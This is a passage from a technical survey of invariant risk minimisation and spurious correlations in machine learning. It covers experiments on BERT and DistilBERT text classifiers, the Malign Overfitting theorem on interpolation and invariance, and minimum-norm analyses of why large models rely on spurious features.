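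For the real sentences, Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model with far more capacity. IRM's advantage over ERM shrank to between 1.5 and 4.3 points, and for the two natural shortcuts it was about as large as the variation between training runs, or smaller. With the inserted marker, the advantage shrank partly because the shortcut was less useful to ERM. A model trained without markers was right about 89% of the time, whereas the marker alone was right 80% of the time in training.

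The effect of sample size fits the overfitting account better. On both natural shortcuts, ERM outperformed IRMv1 when the training set was small. On word overlap, IRMv1 outperformed ERM only at the largest size tested. IRMv1 also did better when a larger share of the examples contained the shortcut, which Dranker and colleagues suggest increases the evidence of instability available to the penalty.

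### A small trainable layer on a frozen model

In the text-classification experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, the model could memorise little of the training data because its only trainable part was a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a compact language model. For film plots, this layer had about 90 training examples per weight, and the main experiment with inserted words also flipped 20% of the labels. The layer could not fit all the training labels, so the penalty continued to affect its weights throughout training.

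The main results cover three ways a shortcut can arise. In the label-generated case, the researchers inserted a word based on the label, and the word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other. In the confounding case, a hidden variable affects both the label and the word. In the selection case, the researchers kept more of the texts in which an existing property, such as length, matched the label, and inserted nothing. The next table gives accuracy on test data with the shortcut reversed.

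| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | News articles | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | Film plots | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | News articles | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | Film plots | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News articles | 75.6 | 83.6 |
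| Selection | Film plots | 20.9 | 70.1 |

Label noise made the penalty more useful. A preliminary search over penalty weights measured accuracy on the reversed news articles with inserted words, averaged over several shortcut strengths. Without label noise, ERM was right on 80.7% of these articles and IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ was right on 73.3%. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRMv1 rose to 80.5%. This agrees with the theory, since the linear layer is too small to memorise the noise.

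The biographies are a less artificial test. Grunenwald and colleagues paired professions such as physician and nurse, and resampled the texts so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. In every test biography, gender went against the profession's majority. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies resemble each other most, accuracy was 8.4% with ERM and 47.1% with IRMv1, which is still below chance.

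Two details weaken the evidence. The researchers chose $\lambda = 100$ for the main experiments by accuracy on reversed data, a rule much like the DomainBed one that favoured IRM. In the same search, ERM beat every IRMv1 setting on all twelve combinations of dataset and noise level with a confounding shortcut. That finding is hard to reconcile with the main results, where IRMv1 is ahead on all three datasets, or with the paper's statement that IRM consistently outperformed ERM in the search.

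### Failures with other causes

Lin and colleagues attribute IRM's poor performance in deep networks mainly to overfitting, but some failures have different causes. The false solution that Kamath and colleagues found in a two-bit problem has zero penalty even with unlimited data and does not fit the labels exactly, so more examples or a smaller network would not remove it. A posterior-based penalty might remove it, but Lin and colleagues do not test that case.

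Some of Dranker and colleagues' runs failed at the opposite end of the margin table. When they reduced the training data to control how common or strong a natural shortcut was, several IRMv1 networks collapsed to a null representation and performed near chance even on the training data. A network in this state has a small penalty because its outputs carry no information. Unlike memorisation, this failure is easy to spot without test data because training accuracy is low.

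Penalising one shortcut does not protect against others. Dranker and colleagues took the models they had trained against word overlap and tested them on HANS, a separate set of misleading sentence pairs, where IRMv1 did worse than ERM. The two methods performed equally well on another outside test set. The researchers suggest that the shortcuts in these test sets differ from those that varied between their training environments.

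A strong penalty can also overcorrect. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler into film reviews as cues for positive and negative opinions. When the name was misleading, ERM was right 57.4% of the time and IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ was right 67.1% of the time, but on unaltered reviews IRMv1 was less accurate, at 71.6% compared with 75.9%. For positive reviews, the misleading name raised IRMv1's accuracy by about five points, so the model had begun to treat the name as a cue for the opposite opinion. With $\lambda = 10$ this reversal did not occur, but the model remained much more sensitive to the names.

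## When fitting every training point rules out invariance

A training algorithm could still reach an interpolating rule that ignores spurious features after the penalty has vanished, but *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some high-dimensional problems this almost never happens. The result holds for any penalty or optimiser, and for every procedure that turns the training data into a linear classifier, as long as the classifier fits all the data with a certain margin.

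The title is a play on "benign overfitting", the name for cases where a model interpolates its training data and still predicts well on new data from the same distribution. In the problem Wald and colleagues study, an interpolating rule can be accurate in the training environments but worse than guessing in another.

### A problem with one spurious direction

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input in environment $e$ is a vector of $d$ numbers,

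$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y(\mu_c + \theta_e\,\mu_s),\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are orthogonal and have lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$. The invariant signal $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The number $\theta_e$, between $-1$ and $1$, sets the strength and sign of the spurious signal $\mu_s$ in environment $e$. The learner has $N_1$ examples from an environment with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ from one with $\theta_2 \neq 1$. The total, $N = N_1 + N_2$, is smaller than the number of dimensions.

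This would be an easy case for IRM with unlimited data. With only one spurious direction and equal variances, two environments are enough by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, so any failure must come from the finite sample.

The robust error is the highest error over all $\theta$ from $-1$ to $1$. For a linear rule that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, it has a simple formula. The label times the score is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\mu_c + \theta\,w^\top\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, and the worst $\theta$ is the one that makes the spurious term as negative as possible. The robust error is therefore

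$$F\!\left(\frac{|w^\top\mu_s| - w^\top\mu_c}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $F$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It reaches 1/2 exactly when $|w^\top\mu_s| \ge w^\top\mu_c$, that is, when the rule relies on the spurious direction at least as much as on the invariant one. If $w^\top\mu_s = 0$, the error is the same in every environment. If not, the error changes with $\theta$, and so does the rate of false negatives, which is why the result also matters for definitions of fairness that require equal error rates across groups.

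A rule separates the training data with normalised margin $\gamma$ if every example satisfies

$$\frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\|w\|\,\sigma\sqrt d} > \gamma.$$

The left-hand side is the example's distance from the decision boundary, divided by $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is roughly the length of a typical input. In high dimensions, the largest normalised margin a rule can achieve on all $N$ examples is about $1/\sqrt N$.

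### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 applies to any two sample sizes above 65, any margin $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$ and any target error $\epsilon > 0$. The spurious strength is $\theta_1 = 1$ in the first environment. In the second it may be positive, zero or slightly negative, down to a limit proportional to $-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{N_2}$. For any such choice, there are signal lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a dimension $d$ for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%.

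- An algorithm can learn a linear classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$ from the training data.
- Interpolation is possible. The plain average of $y_i x_i$ over the training set separates the data with a normalised margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with normalised margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

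The conditions on the parameters are easiest to read in units where $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, so that a typical input has length about 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the impossibility result needs

$$\max(r_c^2, r_s^2) \lesssim \frac1N, \qquad \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \gtrsim 1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}, \qquad d \gtrsim \frac{N}{\gamma^2 N_1^2\, r_c^2}.$$

In words, both signals are short compared with the noise in a single example, the spurious signal is longer than the invariant one by a factor that grows as the margin shrinks, and the dimension $d$ is very large. A learnable invariant rule can still exist because the noise is spread over $d$ directions. Its standard deviation along any one direction is only $1/\sqrt d$, so a signal of fixed length stands out more as $d$ grows.

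### How a margin forces reliance on the spurious direction

The proof splits the weight vector, scaled to length 1, into a part built from the training inputs and a part $u$ orthogonal to all of them:

$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i + u.$$

The part $u$ has no effect on any training score, and it can change the scores of new examples only through $u^\top\mu_c$ and $u^\top\mu_s$. Because the theorem assumes random directions, the sample contains no information about how $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are oriented outside the span of the training inputs. The learner has to choose $u$ without that information, so the two inner products are only about $r_c/\sqrt d$ and $r_s/\sqrt d$. For large $d$, both are negligible next to the contribution from inside the span.

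Independent noise vectors in high dimensions are almost orthogonal, so when a rule lies inside the span, its score on a training example depends almost entirely on that example's own coefficient, with $y_i w^\top x_i \approx \beta_i$. To separate the data with margin $\gamma$, the rule must therefore give every example a coefficient above about $\gamma$, including those from the first environment, where the spurious signal is strongest.

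Each of those examples brings the spurious signal with it, since $y_i x_i$ equals $\mu_c + \theta_e\mu_s$ plus noise. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. Then

$$w^\top\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2), \qquad w^\top\mu_s \approx r_s^2\,(B_1 + \theta_2 B_2).$$

The margin makes $B_1$ at least about $N_1\gamma$. The second environment can weaken the spurious signal if $B_2$ is large, but the weight vector has length 1, so $B_2$ is at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$. Once $r_s^2/r_c^2$ exceeds the ratio in the conditions above, no allowed choice of coefficients can bring $w^\top\mu_s$ below $w^\top\mu_c$, so the robust error is at least 1/2.

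To illustrate the trade-off, let $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, and let the spurious signal be twice as long as the invariant one, so that $r_s^2 = 4r_c^2$. In the high-dimensional limit, the quantities in the table depend only on the coefficients. The last three columns are in units of $r_c^2$ and use the coefficients before scaling to length 1.

| Coefficient per example (first, second environment) | Normalised margin | Invariant part | Spurious part | Average correct score at $\theta = -1$ |
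|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.033 | 900 | 3,200 | −2,300 |
| 1, 24 | 0.0041 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 1, 50 | 0.0020 | 5,800 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

(The "correct score" is the label times the score, so a negative average means that the rule is wrong more often than right.)

Equal coefficients give the largest margin and rely mostly on the spurious direction. The resulting rule does well in the first training environment, where its average correct score is 4,100, but fails when the correlation reverses. Bringing the robust error down to 1/2 requires giving each example from the small second environment 24 times the weight of an example from the first, which cuts the margin to 0.0041. The largest $\gamma$ that the theorem allows for 900 examples is 1/120, or 0.0083. Every rule with that margin therefore has a robust error above 1/2 in this case.

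### An invariant interpolator that the sample does not reveal

The theorem does not rule out an invariant rule that fits every training example. Someone who knew $\mu_s$ could build one by deleting that direction from every input and averaging the remaining $y_i x_i$. With 900 examples in a very high dimension, losing one direction hardly matters, so the new rule would still separate the data with a margin of about 0.033. Its spurious part would be zero and its invariant part would still be 900.

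The learner cannot construct this rule because almost all of $\mu_s$ lies outside the span of the training inputs. The obvious estimate of $\mu_s$ is the difference between the averages of $y_i x_i$ in the two environments. With 800 and 100 examples, the noise in that difference is about 0.11 times as long as a typical input. Under the theorem's conditions, $\mu_s$ is less than about 0.03 times as long as a typical input, so the estimate is mostly noise. Deleting the estimated direction therefore leaves most of $\mu_s$ in place.

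The theorem goes further than the result of Lin and colleagues, which showed that IRM's objective gives every zero-loss model the same value. In the problem that Wald and colleagues construct, a better objective would not help either if the new method still separated the data with the required margin, because the sample does not contain the information needed to identify the invariant interpolator.

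### The IRMv1 penalty favours large margins

The theorem applies only to interpolating rules, so a method designed for invariance could escape it by not interpolating. Wald and colleagues acknowledge this, and in Appendix G they therefore examine the IRMv1 penalty and show that it is biased towards large margins on separable data.

The logistic form of the penalty explains why. As the weights of a separating rule grow and its penalty shrinks, the examples with the smallest margins account for most of the remaining penalty. Take two rules whose margins per unit of weight norm are 0.5 and 0.4 on every example. At norm 10 the margins are 5 and 4, and the penalty in each environment is 0.0011 for the first rule and 0.0052 for the second, a ratio of about 5. At norm 20 the ratio is about 35. At large norms, any direction with a smaller worst-case margin has a penalty many times higher than that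 of the maximum-margin direction. Minimising the penalty among rules of the same large norm therefore selects a direction close to maximum margin.

In the numerical example, the direction with the largest margin has equal coefficients, and it relies on the spurious signal more heavily than any other direction in the table. On data like these, the penalty becomes weak, and the small gradient that remains pushes towards the spurious rule. This argument concerns the minimum of the penalty at a given norm, though, and a training run that stops early or starts in an unusual place might not reach that minimum.

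### Learning in two stages

The algorithm behind the theorem's positive claim splits the data from each environment at random into halves. In the first stage it uses one half to compute an average for each environment,

$$w_e = \frac{2}{N_e}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

In the second stage, the method chooses only the two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the combination $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$. It picks the combination with the highest average correct score on the unused halves, subject to a limit on the size of $v_1$ and $v_2$ and to the invariance constraint that the positive examples have the same average score in both environments.

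The constraint works because each average is the sum of a signal and noise, $w_e = \mu_c + \theta_e\mu_s + \text{noise}$. The positive examples from the two environments differ on average only by $(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\mu_s$, so equal average scores mean that the combined rule gives almost no weight to $\mu_s$, which happens when $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$ is close to zero. With $\theta_1 = 1$, the solution is $w_2$ (the last row of the table) when $\theta_2 = 0$, and $-0.5w_1 + w_2$ when $\theta_2 = 0.5$. In the second case, the spurious signals cancel and half of the invariant signal remains.

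Fresh data matter in the second stage because, on the examples that produced $w_1$, each score includes the inner product of the example's noise with itself. In high dimensions this term is larger than the signal, so an average over those examples would mostly measure how much each example contributed to $w_1$. On new examples the noise is nearly orthogonal to the rule, so the average reflects the signals. The directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are mostly noise, like the estimate of $\mu_s$ above, but noise in an unrelated direction barely affects the score of a new example.

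With two parameters and hundreds of examples, the second stage cannot memorise the sample, so satisfying the constraint there is evidence that it holds in the population. The final rule also falls outside the theorem because it does not separate the training data with the required margin. In the case with $\theta_2 = 0.5$, the coefficient on $w_1$ is negative, so the rule puts negative weight on every example that went into $w_1$. Under the theorem's conditions the invariant signal is too weak to compensate, and the rule misclassifies all of them. With 800 and 100 examples, it makes 400 mistakes on a training set of 900, so selecting by training accuracy would reject it, even though its error on new examples can be arbitrarily low if the dimension is high enough.

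The guarantee holds only if the two environments differ enough in $\theta$ for the difference in average scores to exceed the noise, and if both signals are strong enough given the number of examples in the smaller environment. The learner must also know which environment each example came from.

### Simulations and the Waterbirds test

Wald and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with the proportions used in the table: 800 examples with $\theta_1 = 1$, 100 with $\theta_2 = 0$, $r_c = 1$ and $r_s = 2$. They increased the dimension and adjusted the noise so that $(r_c/\sigma)^2$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$. This keeps the invariant direction about equally hard to learn from an average of the examples at every dimension, so a weaker signal alone cannot explain a drop in robust accuracy. They repeated each run with 15 random seeds.

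The researchers compared ERM, their two-stage algorithm and five methods meant to produce invariance or robustness: IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL, MMD and GroupDRO. CORAL and MMD match the distribution of features across environments, and GroupDRO minimises the largest loss over the training environments. For the second stage of their algorithm, the researchers trained the two coefficients with a V-REx penalty instead of the exact constraint.

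At low dimensions, where the models could not fit every example, the five methods had clearly higher robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew, all five reached perfect training accuracy, and their robust accuracy approached ERM's. IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate and kept its robust accuracy. Its second stage used the same V-REx penalty that failed when applied to all the weights, so the penalty itself cannot be the whole problem. The two uses differed in the number of parameters the penalty had to control.

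The simulation follows the theorem's assumptions closely, so agreement with the theory is expected. The Waterbirds dataset is a harder test. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Wald and colleagues passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed random features from its output and trained linear classifiers on them. They varied the number of random features from too few to fit the training set to enough to fit it exactly, which took around 1,000.

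Here the researchers measured fairness by how similar the false-negative rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier misses, was on water and on land. The baseline was a single linear classifier, trained with or without MinDiff, a penalty that discourages differences in scores between the two backgrounds. In the two-stage version, they trained a separate classifier for each background without the penalty, then applied the penalty only while learning how to combine the two classifiers.

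For the single classifier, the penalty narrowed the gap in false-negative rates only while the model was too small to interpolate the training data. With the two-stage method, the penalty narrowed the gap whether or not the model could interpolate, with an average relative improvement of 20%. This is evidence that a penalty can still affect a model with more features than it needs to fit the data. Because most of the gap remained, it is much weaker evidence that the two-stage method is a practical solution.

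### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem fixes the margin first, then chooses the signal strengths and dimension to make that margin harmful. For a margin of 0.001 in the numerical example, $r_s^2$ would have to be about 13.5 times $r_c^2$ instead of 4. If the signal strengths are already fixed, better rules can also meet a small enough margin. The rule in the third row of the table interpolates with a margin of 0.002, and its robust error is below 1/2. A learner can build this rule from the data just by giving the second environment more weight. So the theorem covers arbitrarily small margins, but it does not show that there is any single problem in which every interpolating rule fails.

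Changing other details can also remove the failure. If the two sample sizes are swapped, so that 100 examples come from the environment with $\theta = 1$ and 800 from the one with $\theta = 0$, the equal-weights rule has an invariant part of 900 and a spurious part of 400. It then interpolates and is right more than half the time in every environment. Two equally large environments with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = -1$ are even more favourable, because equal weights cancel the spurious signal. The theorem's lower limit on $\theta_2$ excludes this second case. The preprint, *Malign Overfitting* (2022), was subtitled "Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance", which describes the result more exactly than the conference version's "Interpolation and Invariance Are Fundamentally at Odds".

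Assuming random signal directions is also a strong assumption, because it leaves the learner with no prior knowledge of where the useful features lie, and such knowledge can be valuable. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) studies rules that depend on at most $k$ of $n$ features. It proves that such a rule generalises to any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the learned rule and the true one, however much the other features change. Finding the right features adds a term of only $k\log n$ to the number of examples needed. The paper also extends the idea to rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates.

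This does not contradict Wald and colleagues. Their interpolating rule also depends on a single direction, $w$, but the distribution along that direction changes with $\theta$ whenever $w^\top\mu_s$ is not zero, so the guarantee does not apply. Sparsity helps only if the learned rule avoids the features that will shift. A sparse learner could still pick a single spurious feature that is very predictive in its training data.

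The theorem also does not cover invariance to a known symmetry, such as rotating an image, where the learner can generate transformed copies of its training data. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) analyses that setting and finds that, in linear regression with more data points than input dimensions, every critical point of the training loss on the augmented data is invariant. In experiments, nonlinear networks needed more data to learn the invariance, and learning it became harder as the number of parameters rose. This last finding is consistent with the simulations with growing dimension, although a learner with a known symmetry knows exactly which changes to ignore.

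Linearity is the other main restriction. A linear rule on fixed features fairly describes the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are frozen, as in the Waterbirds experiment. A network trained end to end also learns its features, and the proof does not establish which ones it would learn. If the earlier layers compressed the photographs into a few features with little noise, the training examples would no longer be nearly orthogonal, and fitting each one would no longer require its own share of the weight.

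A related negative result covers a much wider class of functions but concerns a different kind of robustness. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) considers regression where the true function is smooth and an adversary can shift each input slightly before the prediction. It derives the best adversarial risk that any interpolating method can achieve, including an overparameterised deep network with almost no training error. If the fit is loose, up to a certain degree of interpolation, this risk shrinks at the same rate as for the best method overall. If the fit is close or exact, the risk is much higher and may not converge to zero even for smaller perturbations. Like Wald and colleagues' theorem, this result holds for any training algorithm. But small shifts of single inputs differ greatly from a correlation that reverses across a whole environment,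 and neither result implies the other.

The effect of model size also differs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews work on the "law of robustness", according to which a model needs many more parameters to interpolate smoothly than to interpolate at all. A smooth function's output changes little when its input does, so extra parameters help on this measure. But in Wald and colleagues' problem, the extra dimensions make the training examples nearly orthogonal, which forces an interpolating rule to give weight to every one.

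## Why an error-free invariant rule can need large weights

In the problem Wald and colleagues construct, the training sample does not reveal the invariant interpolator. Training can also miss an invariant rule that is easy to find and makes no errors if that rule needs large weights and a mixture of spurious features and memorised examples fits the same data with smaller weights.

### Error and norm

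Suppose labels are ±1 and an invariant feature always equals 0.1 times the label. Any positive weight on the feature classifies every example correctly in every environment, so the population error is zero. But the weight must be large enough to reach a given margin or loss. For example, a margin of 1 requires a weight of 10.

| Weight on the feature | Population error | Margin | Logistic loss | Squared norm |
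|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 100 |
| 46 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 2,116 |

Features can differ this much in scale simply because one covers more pixels than another. Suppose a cow covers 100 pixels of a photograph and the landscape covers 10,000, and each pixel changes by one unit when its feature changes. Changing the animal moves the image, treated as a vector of pixels, by $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units, while changing the landscape moves it by $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The animal's feature therefore has a tenth of the landscape's scale, even though it determines the label.

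### A hundred training points

A small example shows how the wrong rule can have the smaller norm. It has 100 training points with labels $y = \pm 1$. The invariant coordinate is always $0.1y$. The spurious coordinate equals $y$ on 95 points and $-y$ on the 5 exceptions. Each point also has its own noise vector of length 1, orthogonal to both coordinates and to the other points' noise, as is roughly true of independent noise in high dimensions.

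Let $a$ be the weight on the invariant coordinate and $b$ the weight on the spurious one. Together they give the 95 majority points a margin of $0.1a + b$ and the 5 exceptions a margin of $0.1a - b$. If that is less than 1, the rule has to make up the difference with weight on the point's noise direction, which is memorisation. The minimum-norm separator therefore minimises

$$a^2 + b^2 + 95\,(1 - 0.1a - b)^2 + 5\,(1 - 0.1a + b)^2.$$

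Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2a + 9b = 10$ and $9a + 101b = 90$, so $a \approx 1.65$ and $b \approx 0.74$. The noise directions supply 0.09 of the margin on each majority point and 1.58 on each exception. The table compares this solution with other rules that give all 100 points a margin of 1.

| Rule | Weights $(a, b)$ | Squared norm | Error with 5% exceptions (%) | Error when the spurious relation reverses (%) |
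|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | (10, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorisation alone | (0, 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Invariant feature and memorisation | (5, 0) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious feature and memorisation | (0, 0.89) | 19.8 | 5 | 100 |
| Minimum-norm separator | (1.65, 0.74) | 16.5 | 5 | 100 |

(The errors are for new points whose noise is orthogonal to the training noise.)

The invariant rule's squared norm is no smaller than that of a rule that memorises every point. The minimum-norm separator has about a sixth of the invariant rule's squared norm, but when the spurious relation reverses, its average correct score is $0.165 - 0.744 = -0.579$. When the noise is spread over 1,000 dimensions rather than perfectly orthogonal, scores on new points vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the separator misclassifies nearly all of them.

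The invariant rule and the minimum-norm separator both output exactly $y$ on every training point, so their losses and invariance penalties are equal however the points are divided into environments. Only the norm distinguishes them, and the wrong rule has the smaller norm.

The number of exceptions matters because memorising each one adds to the squared norm. With 25 exceptions instead of 5, the weights become about 4.3 and 0.28, and the squared norm rises to 42.9. The average correct score after a reversal is then $0.43 - 0.28 = 0.15$, so the invariant feature outweighs the spurious one. This average changes from negative to positive between 18 and 19 exceptions. Even with 25, the rule is not invariant. If the spurious coordinate reversed and also doubled in size, the average correct score would fall to about $-0.14$.

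The invariant feature's small scale does no harm here unless the model can use the noise directions to memorise training points. If those directions are removed, the exceptions require $0.1a - b \ge 1$ and the majority points require $0.1a + b \ge 1$. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is $(a, b) = (10, 0)$, and the spurious weight $b$ would still be zero if the invariant feature were a thousand times smaller.

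### The example in the IRM dialogue

The 2019 paper anticipated part of this problem. In its closing dialogue, one of the two students explains that common procedures choose the solution with the smallest capacity among those with no training error, and that spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than the real phenomenon. Her example is a regression in which

$$Y = 10^6\, X_1\cdot\alpha_1, \qquad X_2 = 10^6\, e\, Y\alpha_2,$$

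where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are vectors of length 1 and the training environments are $e = 1$ and $e = 10$. There are $n$ examples and $2n$ input coordinates, presumably $n$ for each variable. She says that the invariant regression on $X_1$ requires large capacity, while the spurious regression on $X_2$ requires little.

Her claim about $X_1$ is correct if capacity means the norm of the weights, since the invariant rule has weights of length $10^6$. Her claim about $X_2$ holds only within a single environment. Recovering $Y$ from $X_2$ takes a weight of length $10^{-6}$ when $e = 1$ and $10^{-7}$ when $e = 10$. A linear rule on $X_2$ that outputs $tY$ in the first environment outputs $10tY$ in the second, so no such rule fits both exactly. If the two environments contribute equally, the mean squared error is smallest at $t = 11/101 \approx 0.11$, where it is still about 40% of the mean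 of $Y^2$.

An exact fit therefore has to use $X_1$ for the rest, which requires large weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that the $n$ training values of $X_1$ are orthogonal vectors of equal length. The minimum-norm fit then uses $X_2$ with $t \approx 0.11$ and still needs weights of length $6.3 \times 10^5$ on $X_1$. Because this fit uses the spurious variable, its $X_2$ part alone would predict about 11 times $Y$ in an environment with $e = 100$. But using $X_2$ reduces the norm by only 37%, rather than by the factor of a trillion that the example seems to imply.

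The example works better with a strong norm penalty or as a classification problem. A strong penalty would favour the compromise rule on $X_2$, which explains 60% of the squared labels with almost no weight. If $Y$ is a label of $\pm 1$, a weight of length $10^{-6}$ on $X_2$ makes no errors in the two environments and gives margins of 1 and 10. The same weight would misclassify everything in an environment with negative $e$. The invariant rule needs a weight of length $10^6$ to reach a margin of 1.

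The other student concludes that invariance "could sometimes help fight the issues of small data and over-parametrization", because a method that looks for invariance should discard $X_2$ and keep $X_1$. Arjovsky and colleagues' penalty is positive for the compromise rule on $X_2$, because that rule's best scale differs between the environments. But the penalty is zero for the minimum-norm fit that mixes $X_1$ and $X_2$, because that fit leaves no residuals. The student's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a model that cannot fit every example, but not for one that does.

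### Counting memorised examples

The trade-off between spurious features and memorisation goes back to Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They study a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both $\pm 1$, which agree on a large majority of training examples. Each example has one invariant feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

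$$x_{\mathrm{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}^2), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}{N} I\right).$$

When $N$ is large, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, as in the 100-point example, and have squared length close to $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorised when the coefficient on its noise vector exceeds a threshold. Raising an example's margin by 1 through its noise vector adds about $1/\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weights, so the squared norm grows roughly in proportion to the number of memorised examples.

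Consider a rule that ignores the invariant feature. If the spurious feature has little noise, a weight of about 1.31 on it gives every majority example the required margin. Only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples, where $a = -y$, need memorising. Sagawa and colleagues construct such a rule with a squared norm of about

$$1.7 + \frac{6.8\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}.$$

A rule that ignores the spurious feature has to memorise examples from every group, because the invariant feature is noisy. With $\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1$, the invariant feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of the $n$ examples, and no positive weight on that feature alone can classify them correctly. Memorising them requires a squared norm of at least about $0.16\,n/\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$. If one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, this bound is more than 40 times the squared norm of the spurious rule.

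The full theorem covers rules that use both features. It assumes at least 100 minority examples, at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, $\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}} \ge 1$, a nearly noiseless spurious feature and a limit on $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}$. If $N$ is large enough, then with high probability the minimum-norm separator has an error of at least 2/3 on some group of examples defined by label and attribute.

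The proof compares the minimum-norm separator with the spurious rule. The separator's norm cannot be larger than the rule's, so the separator can memorise at most one in 200 majority examples. A rule that relied mainly on the noisy invariant feature would have to memorise far more. The separator must therefore put substantial weight on the spurious feature, which makes it fail on new minority examples.

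In one such case, with unlimited data and no noise features, a model trained with equal total weight on each of the four groups has an error below 1/4 on every group. The minimum-norm separator depends only on the margins it must reach, so reweighting the examples in the loss does not change it.

### Model size and worst-group error

Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group error, the highest error over the four combinations of label and spurious attribute. The spurious attribute was gender in the CelebA hair-colour task and background in Waterbirds. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random features of a fixed network's output. Every model in the table was trained with equal total weight on each group, and the figures are percentages from 2020.

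| Data | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Models with no training error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4 | 25.6 | above 60 for the widest |
| Waterbirds | 17.7 | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Simulated data | not reported | 28.5 | about 55 |

Larger models had lower average error, so they would have scored better on test data like the training data. Their errors were highest on the smallest groups, blonde men and waterbirds on land, even though they had fitted every training example in those groups.

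With ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Larger models cancelled the benefit of giving the small groups more weight, but they did not make ordinary ERM noticeably worse.

The simulations suggest that the harm from larger models comes from memorisation rather than size alone. They used 3,000 examples with 100 invariant and 100 spurious features, and 90% of the examples belonged to the majority. When the researchers replaced the spurious signal with noise, or made the groups equally large, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error. Larger models raised worst-group error only when the majority was large enough and the spurious features were at least as informative as the invariant ones.

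Removing majority examples reduces the spurious feature's advantage over the invariant one in the size of weights needed, as the memorisation account predicts. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, a large model reached a worst-group error of 15.1% with 3.4% of the training data. In the 100-point example, keeping the 5 exceptions and 5 majority points reduces the spurious weight to zero. But the invariant weight also falls, to 0.91, which gives new points an average correct score of only 0.09. With noise spread over 1,000 dimensions, about one new point in six would be misclassified.

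Stronger weight penalties also lowered the worst-group error of the large reweighted models but raised their average error. These models no longer fitted all the training data, so the improvement does not show that a small norm favours invariant rules among rules that do fit it all.

### A noiseless invariant feature

In Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, a classifier that uses the invariant feature needs a large norm because that feature is noisy, and the spurious feature adds information about the label. They leave open the case where an accurate invariant classifier exists but training does not find it because its norm is high, as in the 100-point example.

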